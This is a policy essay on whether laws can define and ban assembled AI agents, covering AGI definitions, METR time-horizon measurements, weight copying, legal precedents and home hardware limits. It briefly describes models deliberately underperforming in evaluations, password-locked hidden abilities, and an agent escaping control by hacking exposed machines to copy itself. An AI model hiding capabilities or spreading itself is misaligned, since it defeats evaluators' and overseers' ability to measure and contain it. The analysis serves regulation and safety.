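*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure generality. It takes ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics and memory, and gives each 10% of the total score. A score of 100% would mean matching the versatility of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with both at or near zero for storing new long-term memories.

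That zero would cause trouble in a case about an assembled agent. Scaffolds often include memory software, which might just save notes to a file and feed them back to the model later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as ways of working around a missing ability, so their method gives little or no credit for something an assembler adds on purpose. If a court counted the notes file, the same weights could get a higher score. The total score also doesn't show which abilities are missing, so a law that banned any system above 80% could cover one with no memory. If the law instead banned only systems with high marks in all ten abilities, someone could escape it by removing one.

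Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used six approaches to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the approach based on task performance supported the claim. Google DeepMind's scale of levels, psychological scoring, and a measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it. An economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last approach rejects yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may be out of date, but the differences between them come mostly from the definitions.

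A legislature can write one definition into the statute without waiting for researchers to agree, but that definition has to be complete. Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. The descriptions of the Sanders-Casar bill leave open at least which humans are meant.

### How much freedom does the operator give it?

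The operator's permissions are easier to establish. In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy, named for the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A Codex user is an observer when approval prompts are off and roughly an approver when they are on, and an investigator could check which from a settings file. The same year, Cihon and colleagues suggested a similar approach that scores an agent's autonomy by inspecting its scaffold's code, without running the agent.

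These scales measure permission rather than competence, so a useless agent with its approval prompts off would be at the highest level. Settings also don't reliably show how closely someone is watching. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many of them had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was fairly smooth across model releases, Anthropic thought better models were only part of the explanation.

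*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency separately from intelligence. Boddy and Joseph think existing benchmarks mix the two. They divide agency into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking for help, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. They would measure each trait with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect the trait from the model's internal activity. Regulators could then set a legal limit on agency, much as they set emission standards.

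The proposal has the right target for a ban on autonomy, but Boddy and Joseph have yet to test it. It also fits a single model better than an assembly. The hobbyist's agent contains three models with separate internal activity, so the statute would need a rule for combining three sets of readings. Some of the agent's persistence would also come from the scaffold, because a loop that restarts a model whenever it stops before finishing makes the system persistent even if a probe finds no such trait in the weights.

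### Why can the same model get different scores?

A time horizon is a result for one model, in one scaffold, with one budget, on one set of tasks. Before the main test, METR chooses a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks and fixing spurious failures. This work, called elicitation, is meant to bring out what the model can do, and testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model.

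In February, METR (2026) checked whether its own simple scaffolds had been holding models back. It ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a basic loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, which has extra copies of the model propose and rate each action. METR then repeatedly drew random samples from the results to see how much of any difference was due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a defendant who used GPT-5 would still want the examiner to test it in Codex, where it tended to score lower.

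Some of the failures had little to do with ability. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR's scoring software also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, until somebody noticed and rescored them. The token limit mattered less. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its horizon barely changed. But that result covers one model on one set of tasks, and more tokens helped a great deal with the Olympiad proofs, at least at first.

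A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. METR (2026) warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and has built monitors to catch both this and cheating. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can also cause this deliberately, by fine-tuning a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If a hobbyist's scaffold supplied the password, an examiner who tested the models in a scaffold without it would miss the hidden ability.

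A regulator testing a model before release wants to know the most it could do in anyone's hands, so more elicitation is always better. A court trying someone for possessing a forbidden agent needs to know what the accused's own system could do as it was set up. An examiner who improves the scaffold before running the test is testing a different system.

### A four-hour limit

Suppose a statute bans any agent with a 50% time horizon above four hours, and the accused ran Opus 4.5. METR originally estimated that model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table compares the four-hour limit with three others.

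| Legal limit | Position of the estimate and interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Both entirely above | Banned |
| 4 hours | Estimate above, interval on both sides | Probably banned, with real doubt |
| 8 hours | Estimate below, interval on both sides | Probably allowed, with real doubt |
| 24 hours | Both entirely below | Allowed |

With a four-hour limit, a jury applying the reasonable-doubt standard should acquit. Changing the scaffold wouldn't resolve the doubt, since METR couldn't tell whether ReAct or Claude Code gave the longer horizon. If one scaffold's estimate were 4 hours 10 minutes and the other's 3 hours 50, the verdict would depend on a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same problem arises with models other than Opus 4.5. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which also includes the four-hour limit.

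The agent looks safely over the one-hour limit, but that result depends on the human completion times and the success rate in the statute. If the human times were too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the bottom of the interval would drop to 47 minutes. The horizon would be 27 minutes, and the agent legal, if Congress had written 80% instead of 50%.

Changing the scaffold can also reverse a verdict by a wide margin. If the law banned any agent that solved at least half of the command-line tasks that Li and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 would be banned in OpenHands but allowed in PI, where it solved only about half as many. GPT-6 Astra would be allowed in OpenHands but banned in PI.

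METR has made the measurement more precise since its first estimate for Opus 4.5. With the larger task set it introduced in January, the top of the interval is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.2 times. But the models have also improved, and within weeks Opus 4.6 had an interval about as wide as the first one for Opus 4.5.

### Comparison with a breath test

Courts convict drivers using measurements that also have errors. Breath tests measure alcohol in the breath, and the ratio between that and alcohol in the blood varies from person to person. California dealt with this by setting a limit for breath, at 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres, alongside its limit for blood. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the state's supreme court held that drivers couldn't escape conviction by showing their own ratio was unusual, because driving with that much alcohol in the breath was itself the offence.

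An AI statute could do the same by making it an offence to possess a system that scores above a limit on a named version of a named test. Errors in the human times would no longer matter, because every defendant would face the same official times. Most of the confidence interval would disappear too, since it mainly reflects how the score might change with different tasks. Only the variation between runs would remain, and an examiner could reduce that by running the test more times.

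However, the score might have little to do with the danger. Researchers have studied alcohol and crashes for decades, so a legislature can cite the crash risk at a given blood alcohol level. Nobody has shown that an agent becomes dangerous at a time horizon of four hours, or that a score on programming tasks predicts whether an agent will escape human control. A fixed test would also become less informative as developers trained models on similar tasks.

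Drivers can count their drinks or buy a cheap breath tester, but a hobbyist has no practical way to check an agent against the limit before leaving it to run. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, including human review of runs that may involve cheating. The government could publish the tasks, but then anyone could train a model to do well on them or to fail them on purpose.

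British law uses the lower of a driver's two breath readings. The equivalent for agents would be to convict only when the bottom of the confidence interval for the agent's measured horizon is above the limit. In March 2026 the public model with the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.6, and the bottom of its interval was 5.3 hours, so no limit higher than that could have led to a conviction. A limit of one or two hours would have been much easier to enforce, but it would also have covered models that programmers were using every day. The March test would have been no use for a law aimed at agents that can do a full week of expert work, about 40 hours, because its longest task took less than 30 hours. METR's newer tasks are longer, but when no person has finished a task and researchers have to estimate its length, an estimate of 40 hours could easily mean anything from 10 to 160.

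## What changes when the banned thing can be copied at no cost?

Officials could apply even a perfect test for forbidden agents only to the copies they had found. Finding some of the illegal guns or drugs does a lot of good, because someone has to make, move and store every item. When police seize a pistol, one fewer is in circulation, and dealers who risk arrest charge more for the rest. Models and scaffolds are files, so anyone who has one can copy it for almost nothing.

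### Holding a model and running one

An assembled agent still depends on physical things, because its files do nothing until a computer runs them.

| | A gun or a batch of a drug | Weights and a scaffold | A running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making one more | Takes materials and labour every time | Takes a few clicks | Takes chips and electricity for as long as it runs |
| Moving it | By road, ship or post | By download | The owner can start it on another computer |
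| Seizing it | Reduces the supply | Removes one copy of many | Stops that agent until the owner finds new hardware |
| Enforcement and price | Price tends to rise | Price stays near zero | Price rises if chips become scarce |

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download that in about 47 minutes. A simple scaffold is a few pages of text.

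Running an agent costs a modest amount. Aguirre estimated that a GPT-4-class model needs one to ten H100s to run at human speed. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chips costs between $3 and $29 a day. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A thousand such agents need roughly a thousand times as much hardware, so chip controls could limit how many agents run at once, but not how many people have the files.

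### Encryption in the 1990s

In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. US law then treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime, but copies spread over the internet and reached other countries almost at once. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

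Two academics challenged the export rules in court. One, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It held that encryption source code is expressive because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court then sent the case back to the trial judge, so the 1999 ruling never became binding precedent.

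Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for students. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed book chapter containing the code without a licence but might need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, then sent the case back for the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, the government can restrict speech to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, if it doesn't restrict much more speech than it has to.

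The controls did little to stop PGP, but they weakened the products of companies that obeyed them and left those companies' customers less secure. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with short 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days. In 2015, long after the rules were relaxed, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the old export-grade encryption.

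### A program for unlocking DVDs

Film studios scramble DVDs so that only licensed players can read them. In 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two collaborators released DeCSS, a program that unscrambles DVDs so that people can copy them. Hundreds of websites soon offered it, including the site of the hacker magazine *2600*, published by Eric Corley. Eight studios sued under a 1998 law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection.

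Corley's side argued that an injunction would be futile because the program was already everywhere. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, admitted that this troubled him but granted the injunction anyway, because otherwise people could escape the law by spreading a forbidden program quickly enough. That is a sensible reason to act, but the injunction didn't remove the copies already in circulation.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit went further than *Junger* on speech, accepting that even object code, the version a machine executes, can be protected when one programmer uses it to inform another. But it upheld the injunction because the law targeted what DeCSS makes a computer do. The injunction also barred Corley from knowingly linking to other sites to spread the program.

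People responded by printing the code on T-shirts, rewriting it as a poem and encoding it in a prime number. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. The law was more effective against companies. 321 Studios, which sold popular DVD-copying software in shops, closed in 2004 after losing in court. The law also worried people who had no wish to copy films. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who decrypted software protecting digital music, faced threats of liability for presenting the findings.

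### Files for printing guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, the Texas company that later won the ruling against ATF's kit rule, published files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol. Forbes reported that people downloaded them 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down, because putting them online might count as exporting weapons data. The company complied, but copies stayed up on file-sharing sites. The company sued, and the two sides settled in 2018.

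The settlement didn't end the dispute. As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter that year, and the state made it a crime to give unlicensed people digital instructions for printing a gun. The company's lawyers write in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that its publications in 2012–2013 and 2018 led to "millions of downloads". They have an interest in claiming a large number, and a download doesn't show that anyone printed a gun.

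New Jersey did change how the company distributes the files. The company took them off its website and mailed USB drives to customers for a few months. Since it resumed online publication in 2020, it has screened out unlicensed people in New Jersey. These changes don't affect copies people already had. The state's law punishes distributing the files and printing a gun without a licence, but not merely keeping a copy. The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban possession.

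The Third Circuit rejected the company's challenge in February 2026, in an opinion attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The company had argued that the law was too vague because it covers code that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun, and the same code could be useful to one programmer and useless to another. The judges reasoned that the law covers a narrow group of files and specifies a particular result, and that a jury can decide whether a file produces that result, "irrespective of any other uses it may have".

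This is more favorable to a conversion clause than the Texas ruling against ATF's eight factors. It suggests that a model's thousands of harmless uses wouldn't by themselves make such a clause vague. But the New Jersey law works because everyone knows what a gun is, and an AI law would also have to make clear what a forbidden agent is.

The Third Circuit departed from *Junger* on speech, holding that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. To decide, a court looks at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it conveys. The company lost because its complaint hadn't explained what its files were or how people used them, and the company had declined a chance to add those facts.

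Interpretations of the ruling differ. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun-control group that filed a brief in the case, presents the ruling as confirming that states may restrict such files. That overstates the ruling, because the judges did not decide whether these particular files are protected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. The Supreme Court may yet settle the question. The Court's docket for the case, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that it asked New Jersey to respond to the petition and that the state did so on 25 November.

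### Would weights count as speech?

None of these cases involved model weights. Under the Third Circuit's test, weights look more functional than most code because they are billions of numbers that no one can read as text, and nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run them. Developers could reply that they publish weights to share research, and that other scientists study them to learn how models work.

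A scaffold has a stronger free-speech claim than model weights because it is ordinary source code, often short, that programmers read and adapt. So the scaffold may be harder to restrict, even though it contributes less to an agent's ability. Courts could still uphold a ban on publishing either one. The Second Circuit upheld the DeCSS injunction after accepting that the program was speech, and the Third Circuit remarked that laws against distributing ransomware aren't automatically unconstitutional. Free-speech claims would probably narrow or delay a publication ban rather than defeat it, but even a few months' delay matters when people can copy the file in an hour.

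### The export rule that left out open weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Along with new limits on chips, it required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the control applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that officials would refuse every application by default. The control also covered some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

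The control covered only closed weights, which a developer keeps private. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule would not inhibit the publication of open weights. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, because the drafters had accepted that there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one.

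According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so nobody learned whether it would have kept any weights from leaving the United States. Even if enforced, it wouldn't have covered the hobbyist's three models, because they are open and training each one took a twentieth of the threshold compute.

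Open models have since become much stronger. NVIDIA used one to build its Olympiad system, which reached the gold-medal standard in 2026. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) describes a large European release that October. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) adds that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

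Withdrawing such models would be slow even if users cooperated. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). A ban would probably be harder to enforce against people who download models at home, since most of them don't have lawyers and are harder to locate than companies.

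### How a lawful file becomes a banned one

Suppose a law bans any model that "can easily be modified" to reach a certain score, and adding a published scaffold counts as an easy modification. Write A(m, s) for the score of model m in scaffold s, and S(t) for all the scaffolds that anyone has published by date t. The model's legal status then depends on its best score so far:

C(m, t) = the highest A(m, s) for any s in S(t)

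People keep publishing scaffolds and rarely manage to unpublish one, so C can rise but practically never falls. A model can therefore go from lawful to permanently banned without any change to its weights.

Suppose the legal limit is a score of 50%, and an open model gets the scores that Claude Opus 5 got in tests by Li and colleagues, 30% in the PI scaffold and 57% in OpenHands. If PI is the only scaffold available at release, the developer finds the model well under the limit and publishes it, and a million people download it. A year later, someone releases OpenHands, and all million copies immediately become illegal.

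Drug law has less of this problem. A chemist can invent a new route from a lawful chemical to a banned one, but the lawful chemical usually stays lawful until officials add it to a list, and they can set a date for the change. When ATF reclassified bump stocks, owners had 90 days to comply. Under the conversion clause, no official makes a decision or sets a date, so holders get no warning.

The constitutional ban on retroactive punishment would protect people from prosecution for having held the model before the scaffold appeared. It probably wouldn't protect those who keep it afterwards, because their possession continues. Their best defence would be the one from *Staples*, that they didn't know what the model could now do. People who follow the research closely, including safety testers, would be the most exposed because they would find it hardest to claim this.

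The clause would also let a company make a rival's open model illegal by publishing a scaffold that works well with that model. A researcher who found a way to get much more out of a popular model would have a reason to keep quiet, even though regulators would badly want to know.

Officials could order the main download sites to remove a reclassified model, and most would probably comply. This would stop many casual users from getting it. But nobody has a complete list of the people who already hold copies, and developers can't disable those copies as they could a model on their own servers. A filter that recognises only the exact file would miss altered versions, since even light fine-tuning changes the file.

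A legislature could instead fix a model's legal status on the day of its release. Holders would then know whether their copies were legal, but the copies would remain lawful even after someone had shown how to turn them into the forbidden agent. Another option is to leave the file lawful and ban running it in the new scaffold. That would spare the many people who have an old model on a disk and never use it dangerously, and it would apply to the one stage that still takes hardware and electricity.

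## Could the law reach people who assemble agents at home?

To enforce a ban on running certain agents, officials would have to find the people who run them. They would have many people to check, because assembling agents became a popular hobby in 2026.

### Who assembles agents now?

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free scaffold that connects a language model to the user's files, command line, email, calendar and online accounts. The user chooses the model, which can be hosted by a company or run on the user's own machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that such agents can extend themselves by installing add-ons or rewriting their own code. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on self-modification would therefore cover them, and it would also cover ordinary coding assistants.

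Less than three months after the first version, Willison (2026) counted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like. By May the project had more than 360,000 stars, the sixth most of any on the site. Stars measure interest rather than use. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimates more than 2 million monthly users, but this is a rough figure inferred from web traffic and downloads. According to *Agents Unleashed*, Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists looked for a separate machine to run their agents day and night.

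The boom has since slowed. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied OpenClaw's public registry of "skills", which are instruction files that teach an agent a task. The registry grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, but the number of new ones peaked in March. Changes to OpenClaw's own code fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that interest faded in China, where even grandmothers had installed OpenClaw, because it was hard to set up and the models were expensive to run. Setup may not remain an obstacle, since InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a new version that is easier to install.

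Most of these people want help with errands, and nothing suggests that their agents do expert work across many fields. But they already have a scaffold and can switch to a stronger model by changing a setting.

### How did governments and companies react?

Within weeks, in March 2026, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that some staff had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it. Some employers also banned it from personal phones on the company network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). These measures work through employers, who can inspect their own computers. For everyone else, a government database of software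 flaws published security advice.

Anthropic used a different kind of control on 4 April, when it stopped customers from running OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Customers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for each use, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains. Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). In May the company let subscribers use outside scaffolds again, but with a separate monthly credit.

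Anthropic was trying to control costs, not enforce a ban. Still, the episode suggests that a company hosting a model can cut off a popular scaffold's access almost overnight, though people running the scaffold with downloaded models would be unaffected.

### What can home hardware run?

A rough calculation gives the largest number of agents that a set of chips could run at once. To produce a token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight (some models use only part of their weights for any one token). A model with 100 billion active weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

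MIRI's draft treaty would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Together, these can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If the software keeps them busy 40% of the time, they produce 32,000 tokens per second, which is enough for 640 agents at 50 tokens (nearly 40 words) per second each.

The obvious choice for a home computer is NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. NVIDIA rates it at 209.5 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, about a fifth of an H100's speed. A model with 100 billion weights doesn't fit in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, so the table uses a model with 40 billion, the most Epoch AI thinks the card can hold.

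| Hardware | FLOP per second | Active weights | Tokens per second at 40% use | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 40 billion | about 1,050 | about 21 |
| Sixteen H100s | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 100 billion | 32,000 | 640 |
| Aguirre's running cap | 10²⁰ | 100 billion | 200 million | 4 million |

The last row treats the cap as a limit on the rated speed of the hardware. If the cap counts only the operations the chips perform, the number of agents rises to 10 million. The cap also applies to each connected system separately, so it doesn't limit how many unconnected agents can run. *Keep the Future Human* would require operators to report their computation only once it reaches 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is enough to run 40,000 of these agents.

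All these figures are upper bounds, mainly because they ignore the memory each agent needs for the text it is working on. Epoch AI assumes 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) for 8,000 tokens, a short text for an agent that runs for days. At that rate, 640 agents would need more than three times the memory of sixteen H100s. On the gaming card, the weights and other software leave room for only one agent's text, so the realistic number is one rather than 21. That agent would run at a useful speed. The card can read all the weights about 83 times a second, and each reading yields one token.

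The calculation also leaves out reading long documents and tool results. Lower-precision arithmetic would raise the limits on computation, but it wouldn't remove the shortage of memory. Aguirre's own estimate of one to ten H100s per GPT-4-class model is much more cautious. It would allow one to sixteen agents on sixteen chips, and 10,000 to 100,000 under the cap. Chips are much less efficient when they serve one agent at a time, which may explain much of the difference.

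A hobbyist with one good GPU can run a single agent, or several that take turns using it. A small firm with half a million dollars, the price of sixteen H100 GPUs in 2025, could run dozens of agents and perhaps hundreds.

### How soon does frontier ability reach a home computer?

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. The home models were 6.3 to 7.4 months behind on three measures of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind on a ranking based on people's preferences between answers. The real delay may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. On the preference ranking, the home models were improving by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the leaders.

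Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. By August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

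But few people can run the largest open models at home. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 540 gigabytes even when compressed. That would fill the memory of 17 RTX 5090s, without leaving enough for the computation needed to run the model.

These models didn't need enormous training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, close to GPT-5's 150. GPT-5, released five months earlier, took more than ten times as much computation, according to an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. The hobbyist's three hypothetical models, at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, therefore take about as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5 did.

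Costs are also falling. Aguirre cites studies in which the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year, and the computation needed to reach a given score in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If both trends held for agents, what takes $500,000 of hardware today would take about $11,000 in three years. Image recognition is a very different task, so this only illustrates how quickly a limit set with small firms in mind could begin to affect households.

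A cap on training would probably shorten the delay, because the leading developers would have to stop at the cap while home hardware and training methods kept improving. A ban on publishing strong weights would lengthen the delay, but only for models that nobody has published yet.

### Where could officials step in?

An assembler may deal with several companies before an agent runs, and each of them learns something different.

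| Point of control | What officials could learn | What they would miss | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who buys many chips | Cards already sold, and what any card runs | A register of computer owners |
| Cloud and hosted models | Who rents chips; for hosted models, also the prompts and actions | Anything on the user's own machine | Companies read private work |
| Sites that host weights | Who downloads which model | Copies that people pass on | A record similar to a library's lending history |
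| Scaffold publishers | Which add-ons people publish | Private changes and homemade scaffolds | Small, unless the scaffold reports on its users |
| Payments | Large bills for hosted models | Agents that run on local models | Banks examine ordinary purchases |
| Internet access | Agents that accept connections from outside | Agents behind a home router | Monitoring of everyone's traffic |

Companies that host models can see the most about how people use them, because every instruction and tool request passes through their computers. A company that only rents out chips normally knows who the customer is, how many chips they rent and for how long, but not what the chips are doing. Stricter rules for either kind of company would push some users to run models on their own hardware, where officials can learn much less.

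Chip controls could be built into the chips themselves. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to approved partners, stop working without a renewed licence, or reveal their location by how quickly they answer a signed message. Aguirre thinks such a system could avoid "privacy-shattering surveillance" because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and it could report on computation without giving anyone access to data or models. That is plausible for data centres. To reach hobbyists, governments would have to put the same controls into gaming cards, which would let them locate or switch off millions of personal computers. Aguirre expects most consumers to be unaffected, but concedes that as hardware improves, fixed limits could eventually cover single cards.

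*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests finding hidden chips through supply-chain records, whistleblowers, inspections and electricity use. Electricity use is a poor clue in a home. An RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts, less than a typical hair dryer, and even sixteen H100s draw about as much as an electric-car charger. American courts also limit this kind of search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. In 2018, a federal appeals court let a city collect electricity readings from homes every 15 minutes, partly because the city wasn't using them to look for crimes.

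Scaffold publishers could refuse dangerous add-ons, but first they would have to recognise them. OpenClaw's registry of add-ons, called skills, shows results from three automatic security scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had checked. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The sample came from a small pool, so the rates may differ across the registry. Publishers also cannot simply block every skill that mentions sensitive access, such as running commands or using passwords, because about 85% of the readable ones do.

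Internet scans can find many agents. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a count of about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw that anyone online could reach in late March. Its designers meant it to run privately on the owner's device, but many owners had configured it badly or put it on a rented server. Scans find agents whose owners were careless, and owners who know their agents are illegal will probably take more care.

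Tracking payments has a similar weakness. A large bill from a model company might attract attention, but an agent run locally adds only to the electricity bill. *Governance by Design* also describes tools that let OpenClaw agents hold digital currency and make small payments themselves, so some transactions may never pass through a bank.

A careful hobbyist who already has the card, the weights and the scaffold avoids nearly all of these controls. Police would mostly have to rely on tips, boasts in online forums, or tracing an agent after it caused harm, which is also how they find many home-built guns.

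### Do small builders matter?

Some people would accept that gap because they think the real danger requires scale. One agent on a gaming card can't replace a large part of the workforce or do the research of a whole laboratory, and officials who watched the big data centres would cover the systems that can. Frontier ability also takes time to reach consumer hardware, so defenders can use a new ability for months before hobbyists get it. Defenders would lose much of that advantage under a successful ban, because they couldn't lawfully use the forbidden agent either.

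The opposing view is that one success spreads, because a hobbyist who finds a combination that works can publish the settings and others can copy them in minutes. If 2 million people each ran one copy, they would have half as many agents as the calculation allows under Aguirre's cap, without any machine large enough to monitor. These agents would use smaller models and wouldn't work together unless someone connected them, so they wouldn't equal one huge system. But thousands of people could still use their own copies for harms that don't require agents to cooperate, such as fraud or hacking.

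The risk of an agent escaping human control depends largely on whether it could obtain more hardware. An agent confined to a single card would stay slow and fairly easy to unplug. But *ASTELD* describes exposed copies of OpenClaw, more than 15,000 of which had known flaws that let an outsider run commands on the owner's computer. Many OpenClaw agents also hold passwords and the keys to paid accounts with model companies. An agent that was good at hacking might use those computers and accounts to run more copies of itself. Governments could make that harder by getting owners and software makers to fix the flaws, which would be much less intrusive than searching people's homes for illegal agents.

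## How could a definition reach assembled agents without banning ordinary software?

A good definition could cover an agent running on a gaming graphics card once someone discovers it, though no definition will help police find it. It could also leave ordinary programmers alone and make the companies that can afford testing do most of it. Drafters can borrow several techniques for this from gun, drug and export law.

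### What should count as the agent?

A parts clause like the one for machine guns would cover the most, because nobody could escape it by taking an agent apart each night. But it would also cover ordinary software unless it required intent, as the silencer clause does. A clause that required intent would mostly catch people who left a record of their plans.

Without any rule about parts, companies can argue that each component is harmless. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because of differences in privacy law. Someone who assembles an agent could make the same argument about its parts. A law could counter that argument by defining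 the agent as the models and the connecting software together.

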